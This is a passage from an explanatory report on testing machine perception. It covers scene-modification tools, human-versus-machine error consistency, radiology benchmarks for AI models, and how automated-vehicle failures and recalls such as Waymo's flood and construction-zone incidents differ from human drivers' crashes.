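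MultiTest first finds the road surface in the lidar data and picks a position where a new car won't overlap anything. It then renders the car as the original camera and lidar would have recorded it, and removes whatever the car would hide. The correct output can be worked out without a human labeller. The system should find the new car at its known position and still find everything it found before, except what the new car hides.

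MultiTest guides its search with a score that rises when the system misses an object, reports one that isn't there or puts a box in the wrong place. The first two kinds of error count more when they are close to the car carrying the sensors. MultiTest keeps an inserted car only if the score goes up, and adds at most three per scene.

Gao and colleagues tested five detection systems on 200 scenes. For three-dimensional detection, inserting cars in random valid positions lowered average precision by a mean of 8.95 points, while guided insertion lowered it by 22.80 points. For boxes in the flat image, the drops were 11.49 and 18.47 points. The guided figures don't predict performance in traffic, because the tool kept only inserted cars that raised the score.

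Gao and colleagues checked realism by asking sixteen people to rank MultiTest's scenes against those from three simpler versions of the method. The participants clearly preferred MultiTest, but the simpler versions were fairly easy to beat because they put cars in random places or pasted them in from other recordings. A better test would have asked participants to tell altered scenes from untouched ones.

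They also retrained the systems on some of the altered scenes and tested them on others. Average precision rose from 69.08% to 86.17% with guided insertion and to 84.07% with random insertion, so guidance added little to fixing failures, though it was very helpful for exposing them. Because the test scenes also contained inserted cars, the improvement may partly reflect practice with such cars.

The tool also works less well on crowded streets, where room for another car is hard to find. Scenes made this way will probably include too few busy streets, where cars often hide one another.

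### Predicting the effect of combinations

A lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur but fail when both occur together. The number of such combinations grows too fast to test them all. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested single changes and pairs, and predicted the results for larger combinations.

With three kinds of change, such as blur, contrast and scale, and six levels of each (including none), there are 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have a single change, 75 have two and 125 have all three. If the changes act independently, the tester can predict accuracy on a combination by multiplying the accuracies for each change. A model that gets 90% of images right under the first change, 80% under the second and 70% under the third should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. The tester can check this assumption against results for pairs.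 Where it doesn't hold, a statistical model trained on the results for single changes and pairs can predict accuracy under all three.

On four image tasks and one language task, the method predicted results for three or four combined changes with an aggregate error below 7%, and needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. Like an average score, a low aggregate error can hide a large error on one combination. Someone looking for the worst case should therefore use the predictions to choose combinations, then test the model on them.

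### Looking through recorded driving

Some difficult inputs are already in recorded data. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, distinguish detecting unusual cases in existing data from generating them in simulation. Detected cases have actually happened, and a developer who knows how much driving the recordings cover can estimate how often they happen, which is necessary for importance sampling.

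Finding difficult inputs is still laborious. Suppose a company has 10 million ten-second clips, and a condition appears in one clip per million. An automatic filter that catches 90% of the relevant clips and wrongly flags 1% of the others would return 9 useful clips among about 100,000 useless ones. Watching all the flagged clips would take about 280 hours, a hundredth of the time needed to watch everything, but reviewers would see only one useful clip every 31 hours on average.

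A filter also needs some measure of "unusual". Rahmani and colleagues note that a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no challenge to the car, and that high speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn may be dangerous together even if each is normal.

Disagreement between models may also help identify difficult inputs. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran several detectors on the same scenes and used the spread of their answers as a rough measure of uncertainty. This measure needs no labels, so a developer could apply it to any amount of recorded video. But all the detectors were trained on the same public collection of photographs, so they may make the same mistakes, and the measure would miss any scene they all got wrong in the same way.

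Recordings also can't contain what hasn't happened yet. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which were new when they first appeared on the streets but not necessarily rare. A developer searching recordings made before then would have found none.

### Putting failures into groups

A developer with 500 failures needs to know what they have in common. This is fairly easy with rendered pictures, because each one comes with the exact settings used to make it. When Shu and colleagues plotted pictures of a cap, the misclassified ones formed clusters according to viewpoint or lighting. A tester could use the settings to describe a cluster as "seen from below" without guessing.

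Photographs have no such record. A program can cluster them by the model's internal features, but as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found with X-rays, the clusters may match a real subgroup well in one dataset and hardly at all in another. Even when a cluster is real, a person has to work out what its images share. If a detector misses a group of pedestrians at dusk, the cause could be the fading light or their dark coats, and a developer who guesses wrong will spend money on the wrong training data. The developer can check by collecting new images that separate the two explanations, such as dark coats at noon and pale coats at dusk, and seeing which ones the detector misses.

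### What people who test these systems ask for

In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work on testing automated driving. They identified seven demands from the answers, including more diverse corner cases, a smaller gap between simulation and the real world, and better test cases written by large language models.

Search seems to be less common in industry than in research. Among respondents who tested complete driving systems, 72% used scenarios based on expert knowledge, and most of these people worked in industry. Search methods for testing separate modules, such as perception, were more common in research institutes. Search typically requires simulation, which 62% of the academic respondents used, while 53% of those in industry focused on real-world testing.

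These figures are only a rough guide. Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails, received 206 replies, kept 90 and added ten answers from a pilot group. Of the 100 respondents, 59 worked in research institutes, so the sample is weaker evidence about car companies than its size suggests.

### When a search finds nothing

Simulation can produce failures that would not happen on the road and miss others that would. Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated stop signs, where fog and a low sun did the most harm. They compared the findings with recordings from a test vehicle because they considered simulated data insufficient on its own. The comparison was qualitative, so it supports the general pattern but not the exact size of each effect.

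Recognising the sign counted as a success only if the car could still stop in time. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that first recognises the sign at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop on dry asphalt but not on wet. A search that changed only the picture, and kept the required distance at 26 metres, would wrongly count the wet case as a success.

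More generally, a search covers only the factors people give it. Shu and colleagues' program could move a lamp but not add rain, and MultiTest can add a car but not a baby. In TestifAI, too, the user chooses which kinds of change to test.

Even within those factors, failing to find a weakness is little evidence that none exists. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AlexNet gave the correct label a slightly higher probability than at the start, so a tester who stopped there would have seen no weakness. After 500 steps, the probability was 2.27%. Uesato and colleagues reran one standing agent from every starting condition that had made it fall during training. It didn't fall in any of these reruns, although it still fell from other starting conditions. When random testing finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a search that finds none gives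 no such limit unless the tester knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

A tester can get some idea of this by planting a weakness on purpose. Shu and colleagues trained a version of ResNet34 only on pictures taken from within 30° of the horizontal, so its training included no views from directly above or below. They then ran the search on a can, with the full range of camera positions. The misclassified pictures formed two large groups, one showing the can from above and the other from below. This shows that the search can find a weakness of that size in a factor it controls. Planting smaller weaknesses would show at what size the search begins to miss them.

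## Do people and machines fail on the same images?

Much of the testing described so far relies on people's judgment of what is difficult. Experts filled the CV-HAZOP checklist with things they expected to confuse an algorithm, and people decide which factors a search may vary. This works well if a machine tends to fail on the same images as people. Otherwise, testers may focus on fog and glare and miss failures on images that people find easy.

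If people and machines fail on different images, the same accuracy figure also means different things for each. A radiologist and a program might both be right in 95 cases out of 100, but the radiologist misses faint fractures while the program misses some obvious ones. Hospitals have ways of catching a missed faint fracture, such as a second scan when the pain persists, but may have no way of catching a missed obvious one.

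### Measuring shared failures

Two accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, to right and wrong answers:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

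Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is what their accuracies, p1 and p2, would produce if their failures were unrelated:

expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Kappa is 1 if the two fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two observers are each 95% accurate. By chance, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of images. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05. In a test of 1,000 images, each observer fails on 50, and they share five of those failures. If their failures were unrelated, they would share 2.5 on average, and would share five or more about one time in ten.

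When both observers have the same error rate e, kappa also gives the chance that one fails on an image the other got wrong:

chance of a repeated failure = e + kappa × (1 − e)

Kappa has two limitations. It can reach 1 only if the observers are equally accurate. In one test with silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. At those accuracies, kappa would be only 0.56 even if the network failed on every image that the person failed on. Kappa also ignores what the wrong answers were, so it counts a shared failure when one observer takes a cat for a dog and the other takes it for a car.

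### Laboratory comparisons

The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. The images were silhouettes, line drawings, ordinary photographs and "cue-conflict" images, in which the outline belongs to one object and the surface texture to another. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people took each test, except the one with ordinary photographs, which two people took.

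The study gives these average kappas for the 1,280 cue-conflict images. The last column converts them into repeated failures for imaginary observers who each fail on 5% of images:

| Pair | Kappa | Share of one observer's failures that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 | 36% |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 11% |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 | 11% |
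| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 73% |

By chance, the share would be 5%. People therefore failed on quite a few of the same images as one another, but the networks' failures were mostly unrelated to theirs. The newer networks were no more like people than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. CORnet-S was particularly disappointing, because its developers had modelled it on the primate visual system and it led a benchmark for resemblance to the brain. Even its highest kappa with any person was below the lowest kappa between two people.

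The networks agreed with each other more than people did, so a second network is a poor backup. If ResNet-50 and CORnet-S each failed on 5% of images with the kappa in the table, both would fail on about 36 images in 1,000. ResNet-50 and a person would both fail on about six, if the person was paying attention. The agreement between networks also supports the earlier worry about using disagreement between detectors to find difficult inputs.

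Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 90 people, 85,120 trials, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. On 12 of these sets, including rotated, noisy and low-contrast pictures, the best models were more accurate than people. They still made different errors from people, and the more accurate models' errors were no more like people's than those of the other models.

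People did better than the models on the other five sets, which contained sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. On these sets, the models that came closer to human accuracy also failed on more of the same images as people.

Training data seemed to matter more than network design. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, made some of the most human-like errors. On sketches, a few such models agreed more with people than with standard networks. But a large training set wasn't enough by itself. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people, yet its error consistency with them was low.

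The 2021 group suspected that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. As evidence, they found that two networks of different designs trained on the same data made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different data.

### Newer measurements

In some of these tests the images were so distorted that people were guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data and found that people did no better than chance in 11 of 65 conditions. When observers are all guessing, kappa will be close to zero however similar they are, so including such conditions makes all observers look less alike.

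They sorted the conditions by how difficult people found them:

difficulty score = (mean on distorted images − mean on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images

Each mean is the average of people's accuracies, converted to log-odds, and the spread is the standard deviation. A score of −2 means people did two standard deviations worse than on clear pictures. The score puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale, but the data for each condition come from only four people.

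Xu and colleagues then compared three families of model at moderate and severe levels of difficulty. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and text together, made the most human-like errors overall. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others, are typically more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures, but at moderate difficulty their errors were less human-like. At severe difficulty, CNNs made the least human-like errors, and under heavy blur or noise their error consistency with people was almost zero.

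No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. People's accuracy also varied less from one kind of distortion to another, while a model could do very well on one and very badly on another. A model that handles noise may therefore fail on an equally difficult amount of blur.

The vision-language models in this study were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. The large multimodal models of 2026 were trained on far more data. The 2021 results give some reason to expect more human-like errors from them, but these figures don't show how much more.

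### Viewpoint

Researchers have identified several reasons for the difference. One is that people are very good at recognising familiar things from unfamiliar angles. Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of objects in unusual poses. They needed that time:

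| Viewing time | Correct answers by people |
|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.9% |

When people had only 40 milliseconds to view an image, they made many mistakes, as the networks did, but not the same ones. On some pictures, every network was wrong but few people were, and on others the reverse was true. People seemed to rely more on an object's overall structure, and the networks on its details.

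Extra processing time may be part of the explanation. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment in which people took steadily longer to name an object the further it was rotated from upright. An ordinary feed-forward network does the same amount of computation for every picture. The 2022 paper suggests that people use recurrent processing, in which later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. That may well be right, but recurrence alone isn't sufficient, because CORnet-S is recurrent and made almost the same errors as ResNet-50.

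Training on more angles is hard because rotating a flat picture doesn't show hidden parts of an object, such as the underside of a chair. According to the 2022 paper, developers would have to collect a very large number of photographs taken from different angles to match the training sets of the best networks of the time, one of which used 300 million images.

### Misleading context

Yuille and Liu's monkey with the guitar showed that surroundings can strongly influence how a machine identifies objects. *ORIC* (2025) tests vision-language models for the same weakness with yes-or-no questions about photographs. Some questions are about an object that is present in an unlikely setting, and others are about an object missing from a setting where one would expect it.

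Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, answered about 68% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same answer to every question. People who checked 300 of the questions found problems with only six, so faulty questions can't explain scores this low. The check didn't measure how many questions people would answer correctly under a time limit, but they would very likely do better than Phi.

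The largest models have become much better at describing scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared a decade of models on two sets of pictures, one much harder for the older models. On the harder set, the older models often misidentified objects, or recognised them but left them out of the description. The newer multimodal models seldom left out anything relevant that they had recognised, but they still made occasional strange mistakes. Google's Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun, an error that a tester listing hazards probably wouldn't anticipate.

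### Texture and shape

Cue-conflict images test whether an observer classifies objects by shape or by texture. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, most people call it a cat, while standard CNNs are much more likely to call it an elephant. The 2021 comparison found that vision transformers and several models with large training sets relied more on shape, but none relied on it as much as people did.

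One group of models in that study was trained on adversarial perturbations. The stronger this training, the more the models relied on shape rather than texture, as people do. But the training also made them more vulnerable to ordinary noise and other random damage, and rotating the image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. A model can therefore resemble people in one respect without being as robust as they are.

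Reliance on texture may also explain why CNNs did so badly under severe distortion in the 2026 analysis. Heavy blur removes fine surface detail and leaves a rough outline, which is of little use to a network that depends on that detail.

### Where machines do better

By 2021, the best models beat people on 12 of the 17 altered sets when people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Low contrast may be easier for a network than for a person because the network receives the brightness of every pixel as an exact number, which preserves faint differences that a person could easily miss in so short a time.

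Machines can also be better at some fine distinctions. *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test in which 17 radiologists and four multimodal models tried to tell real X-rays from AI-generated ones. For chest X-rays from a specialised image generator, the radiologists' accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% and the models' from 52% to 89%. The best model beat every radiologist, but the worst did hardly better than guessing. For fakes made with ChatGPT, the best radiologist was 92% accurate and the best model 85%.

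When the radiologists judged the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing the study's purpose, only 41% of them noticed that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average.

Machines should also have an advantage in long, monotonous searches, because a network with fixed settings processes the last picture exactly as it did the first. Tired observers can make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment, which is partly why the 2020 paper recommends showing each person the images in a different random order. If everyone saw the same pictures last, fatigue alone would make their errors look consistent.

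Some machines also have sensors that people lack, such as lidar, which did far better than a camera in the earlier simulations with a pedestrian. Comparisons that give people and machines the same photograph leave out this advantage.

### Difficult scans

Radiology tests can compare machines with trained specialists, whereas naming a dog or a chair takes no expertise. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For each case, they saw one image and had to name the single most specific diagnosis. Exact answers earned one point, and partly correct answers earned half a point. Two months later, the same group added a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

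| Reader | Tested (models only) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, high-thinking mode | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

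The best score by a model nearly doubled in about three months, but the trainees' reported score of 45% looks doubtful. In the original paper's breakdown by type of scan, they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would give an overall score of about 56%. GPT-5's breakdown does match its total. If 56% is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro in high-thinking mode only matched the trainees, and its web version still scored below them.

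The scores don't show whether the models failed on the same cases as the radiologists. The radiologists lost 17% of the points and GPT-5 lost 70%, which add up to less than 100%, so they could have had no failures in common. Some cases suggest that the models had trouble with things radiologists found clear. In one scan, radiologists could plainly see a swelling at the lower end of the ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder. GPT-5 missed it and described cysts in both kidneys, although both kidneys were normal. GPT-5 also failed on a case of acute appendicitis, a common emergency, that Gemini 3.0 Pro later diagnosed correctly.

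More reasoning time barely improved GPT-5's score. When Datta and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

### Equal accuracy with different risk

A second version of the exam also measures confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tests 16 models, including some released in 2026, on 200 cases worth a maximum of 2,000 points in total. Readers rate their confidence and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident mistake loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

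Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly, with full confidence, and earn ten points for each, or 1,200 in total. The first admits to not knowing the other 80 and stays at 1,200. The second guesses confidently on all 80, gets them wrong and loses ten points for each, which lowers the score to 400 even though both readers diagnosed 60% of cases correctly.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The same model was 26 points behind radiologists on the first exam, even in its high-thinking mode, so progress in AI can't explain why the gap nearly closed. The new cases may have been relatively harder for people, or the radiologists may have answered "I don't know" more often, which lowers their accuracy but protects their score.

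Experts can be badly overconfident too. Guetta (גואטה, 2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), reports an Israeli study in which professionals' diagnostic accuracy fell to about 37% on difficult X-rays while their confidence stayed very high. The radiologists' lead on the second exam therefore shows only that they judged their own limits better than the models did.

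### Are the comparisons fair?

Whether people or machines score higher can depend on how long people see each image. The Tübingen experiments showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that interrupts further processing in the brain, so that people would have little more time than a feed-forward network needs. This is a good way to compare machines with people's first impressions, but a machine that scores higher under these conditions may not see better than a driver who can look at a strange shape for two seconds. The results for unusual poses suggest that the extra time matters a great deal.

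People and networks also learn from different material, and no experiment can make this equal. People see the world for years, from all angles and in motion, while a network may have seen millions of pictures with the same distortion that a test uses. *LAION-C* (2025) finds that modern models' scores have levelled off on an older set of corrupted images but still differ widely on its own new distortions. The older set is also closer to LAION, a huge collection of web images used in training. Its distance from LAION is about 40 on a statistical measure of how different two image collections are, compared with about 70 for the new set. Some of the apparent progress since 2021 may therefore come from familiarity with the test conditions.

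The design of a test can favour people or machines. A cue-conflict image has, for example, a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, so the testers have to decide which counts as correct, and choosing the outline favours people. In Radiology's Last Exam, GPT-5 found two abnormal joints between the bones of one foot but reported only one, probably because the instructions asked for a single diagnosis. A radiologist writing an ordinary report would have mentioned both. But the radiologists in the study were also at a disadvantage, because they had to work without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally have.

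Choosing test images because one side got them wrong distorts the comparison most. Suppose a person and a machine each get 95% of 1,000 images right, and their failures are unrelated. On the 50 images the machine got wrong, the machine scores 0% and the person about 95%. Testing on the person's failures reverses these scores, even though the two are equally accurate on the full set.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a dispute over the "recognition gap". In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who could name it often fell suddenly at the last step, for example from 90% to 20%, a gap of 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, and Ullman's group concluded that people use features that the machines of the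 time didn't.

But the original researchers had used people's failures to decide where to stop cropping. When later researchers let a machine choose the crops, the machine had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from how the researchers selected the pictures.

Radiology's Last Exam has a milder version of the problem. Radiologists and trainees submitted the cases, and two experienced radiologists kept only those with one clear diagnosis that the image alone could establish. Cases that radiologists can't diagnose had little chance of being included, which favours the specialists. A fairer test would draw cases at random from a hospital's records and confirm the diagnoses by surgery or later scans, but most cases would be routine, so it would need a very large sample to include many difficult ones. An easier option is to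 collect one set of images that people find difficult and another that machines find difficult, test new observers and models on both, and report the two results separately.

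## How do the worst cases of automated vehicles differ from those of human drivers?

Human drivers fail mostly because they are drunk, tired, distracted or in a hurry, and these conditions vary from one driver to the next. Software doesn't get drunk or tired, so automated vehicles fail mostly because of what is in front of them, and every vehicle running the same version is liable to fail in the same way. This common account is broadly right, but both parts of it have large exceptions.

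### Why people crash

In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, linked many of these deaths to what drivers had done or the state they were in:

| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2023 | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver with at least 0.08% alcohol in the blood | 12,429 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,775 | 29% |
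| Distraction | 3,275 | 8% |
| Drowsiness | 633 | 1.5% |

A death caused by a drunk driver who was also speeding is counted in two rows, so the shares can't be added together. The figure in the last row is almost certainly too low, because no test can show after a crash that the driver was sleepy, the way a blood test can detect alcohol. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, has estimated that drowsy drivers are involved in about 18% of fatal crashes.

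For NHTSA's best-known study of crash causes, investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and looked for the last failure in the chain of events that led to each one. Singh's summary for the agency, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), attributes that failure to a driver in about 94% of cases. As Singh warned, the last failure is not the whole cause of a crash, so the figure doesn't show that automation could prevent 94% of crashes, though people often quote it that way.

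About 41% of the drivers' failures were recognition errors, such as inattention or not looking properly, and 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. So people also fail at perception, slightly more often than at decisions, but typically because they weren't looking. A camera records continuously, but the software may still misread the images.

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same crashes in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). They estimated that automated vehicles would prevent about a third of the crashes if they eliminated only sensing errors and driver incapacity, such as falling asleep. To prevent most of the others, the vehicles would also have to drive more cautiously than people do.

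A driver's state doesn't explain all of the worst cases, though. About three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on American roads die in the dark, when even an attentive driver sees badly. More than half of American flood drownings happen after somebody drives into the water, according to figures quoted by the National Weather Service. Many of those drivers were presumably sober and awake, and saw the water but misjudged it.

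### Failures that a whole fleet shares

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day whether or not the vehicles fail together. The spread around that number is very different. If the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles is ρ, then

standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

where n is the number of vehicles and p is each one's chance of failing.

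| Correlation between two vehicles | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 1 | 31.6 |

In the last row, no vehicles fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. This is an idealisation, because vehicles with identical software drive on different streets in different weather, and a flood in Texas doesn't affect those in Arizona. Human drivers' failures aren't independent either, since black ice or New Year's Eve affects many drivers at once. Still, even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation.

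Even when the long-run number of failures is the same, it matters whether they are spread out or happen all at once. A hospital can treat one casualty a day for years but not a thousand in one night. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when vehicles fail together. If vehicles fail independently, a fleet of 1,000 that averages one failure a day has a 37% chance of getting through one day without a failure and practically no chance of getting through two weeks. If they all fail together, the fleet has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days. The rule of three applies to independent trials, so a thousand cars that would all have failed together count as only one trial.

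Shared software also has a big advantage, because a robotaxi company can correct its whole fleet in a day. Nobody can do that with human drivers, and drunk driving has killed many people since its danger became common knowledge. The events of 2026 provide mixed evidence on whether fleet-wide corrections work.

### What comparisons of crash rates show

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances and used a statistical model to see which conditions were more typical of each group. In most of the situations it examined, the automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human drivers. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when their odds were 5.25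 times as high, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as high.

The study compares crashes with other crashes and has no figures for how many miles each group drove at dusk. It therefore can't show that automated vehicles crash five times as often at dusk, although press reports often interpreted it that way. In an invented example where both groups drive the same distance, human drivers have 90 crashes by day and 10 at dusk, while automated vehicles have 9 by day and 5 at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 10/90 for human drivers and 5/9 for automated vehicles, which is five times as high, even though the automated vehicles had half as many crashes at dusk.

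Crash records also differ between automated vehicles and human drivers. Companies testing automated vehicles in California must report even a light bump, which two human drivers might settle without telling anyone. Dawn and dusk take up a small part of the day, so the result for those hours probably depends on few crashes. Many of the vehicles were also prototypes or ordinary cars with driver assistance. These limitations make the finding a poor estimate of the risk, but it is still a good reason to test perception in low sun and fading light.

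*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with human benchmarks for the same cities. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The researchers all worked for Waymo. An earlier study of 25.3 million miles, by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims, which neither side can easily leave unreported. It found two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

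Company funding is a reason to check the choice of benchmark, and people outside the company have also analyzed the data. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, which both supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's latest figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling.

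An advantage this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the benchmark, but it may not hold for kinds of driving that the data don't cover. Waymo launched freeway rides only in 2025, after Kusano and colleagues' data end, so their result is very weak evidence about freeways.

### The flooded lane

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle driving without passengers in San Antonio, Texas, encountered the rare condition used as an example so far, a flooded lane. The road had a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

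The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. (An American recall doesn't require cars to go back to a workshop, and companies usually fix software faults by sending out an update.) The figure means that any of the vehicles could have driven into water in the same place, not that all of them would have done so that day.

This was mainly a decision error. A perception test that measured only whether the software detected flooded lanes would have counted the encounter as a success. The word "potentially" leaves some room for doubt, because a camera captures the surface of the water but not the road beneath it, so the software may have been unsure of the depth. If so, the decision error was to slow down instead of stopping in response to that uncertainty.

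Waymo restricted the whole fleet's operating conditions the same day, changing its maps and keeping vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. When NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall in May, the permanent remedy was still under development. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions were apparently not enough.

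### Closed lanes and construction zones

The clearest evidence of shared failure comes from freeways. Except for the autumn, the dates below come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from press accounts of a later filing, in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* ("Driverless taxis have two more major safety faults").

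| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One vehicle passes ramp closure signs and enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five vehicles do the same |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of all affected vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more vehicles enter closed freeway lanes |
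| 6 November | Waymo restricts freeway driving near closures |
| 9 November | Three more vehicles enter closed lanes |

The thirteen spring incidents fell on only three days. If the vehicles had failed independently, the incidents would be very unlikely to cluster like this. The vehicles shared software, but those that entered the same closure on the same night also encountered the same signs and cones, and a badly marked closure could mislead human drivers too. To tell whether the software or the markings explain the clustering, one would need to know how many human drivers made the same mistake there.

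Perception failed in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that its vehicles there "did not recognize" the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it said, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second fault would be a decision error. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made vehicles slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

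Tiền Phong describes the first eight autumn incidents as failures to recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, so perception seems to have been at fault again. There were thirteen incidents before the update and eleven after it, so the new software still failed at some closures. Judging whether the update helped would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly in each period.

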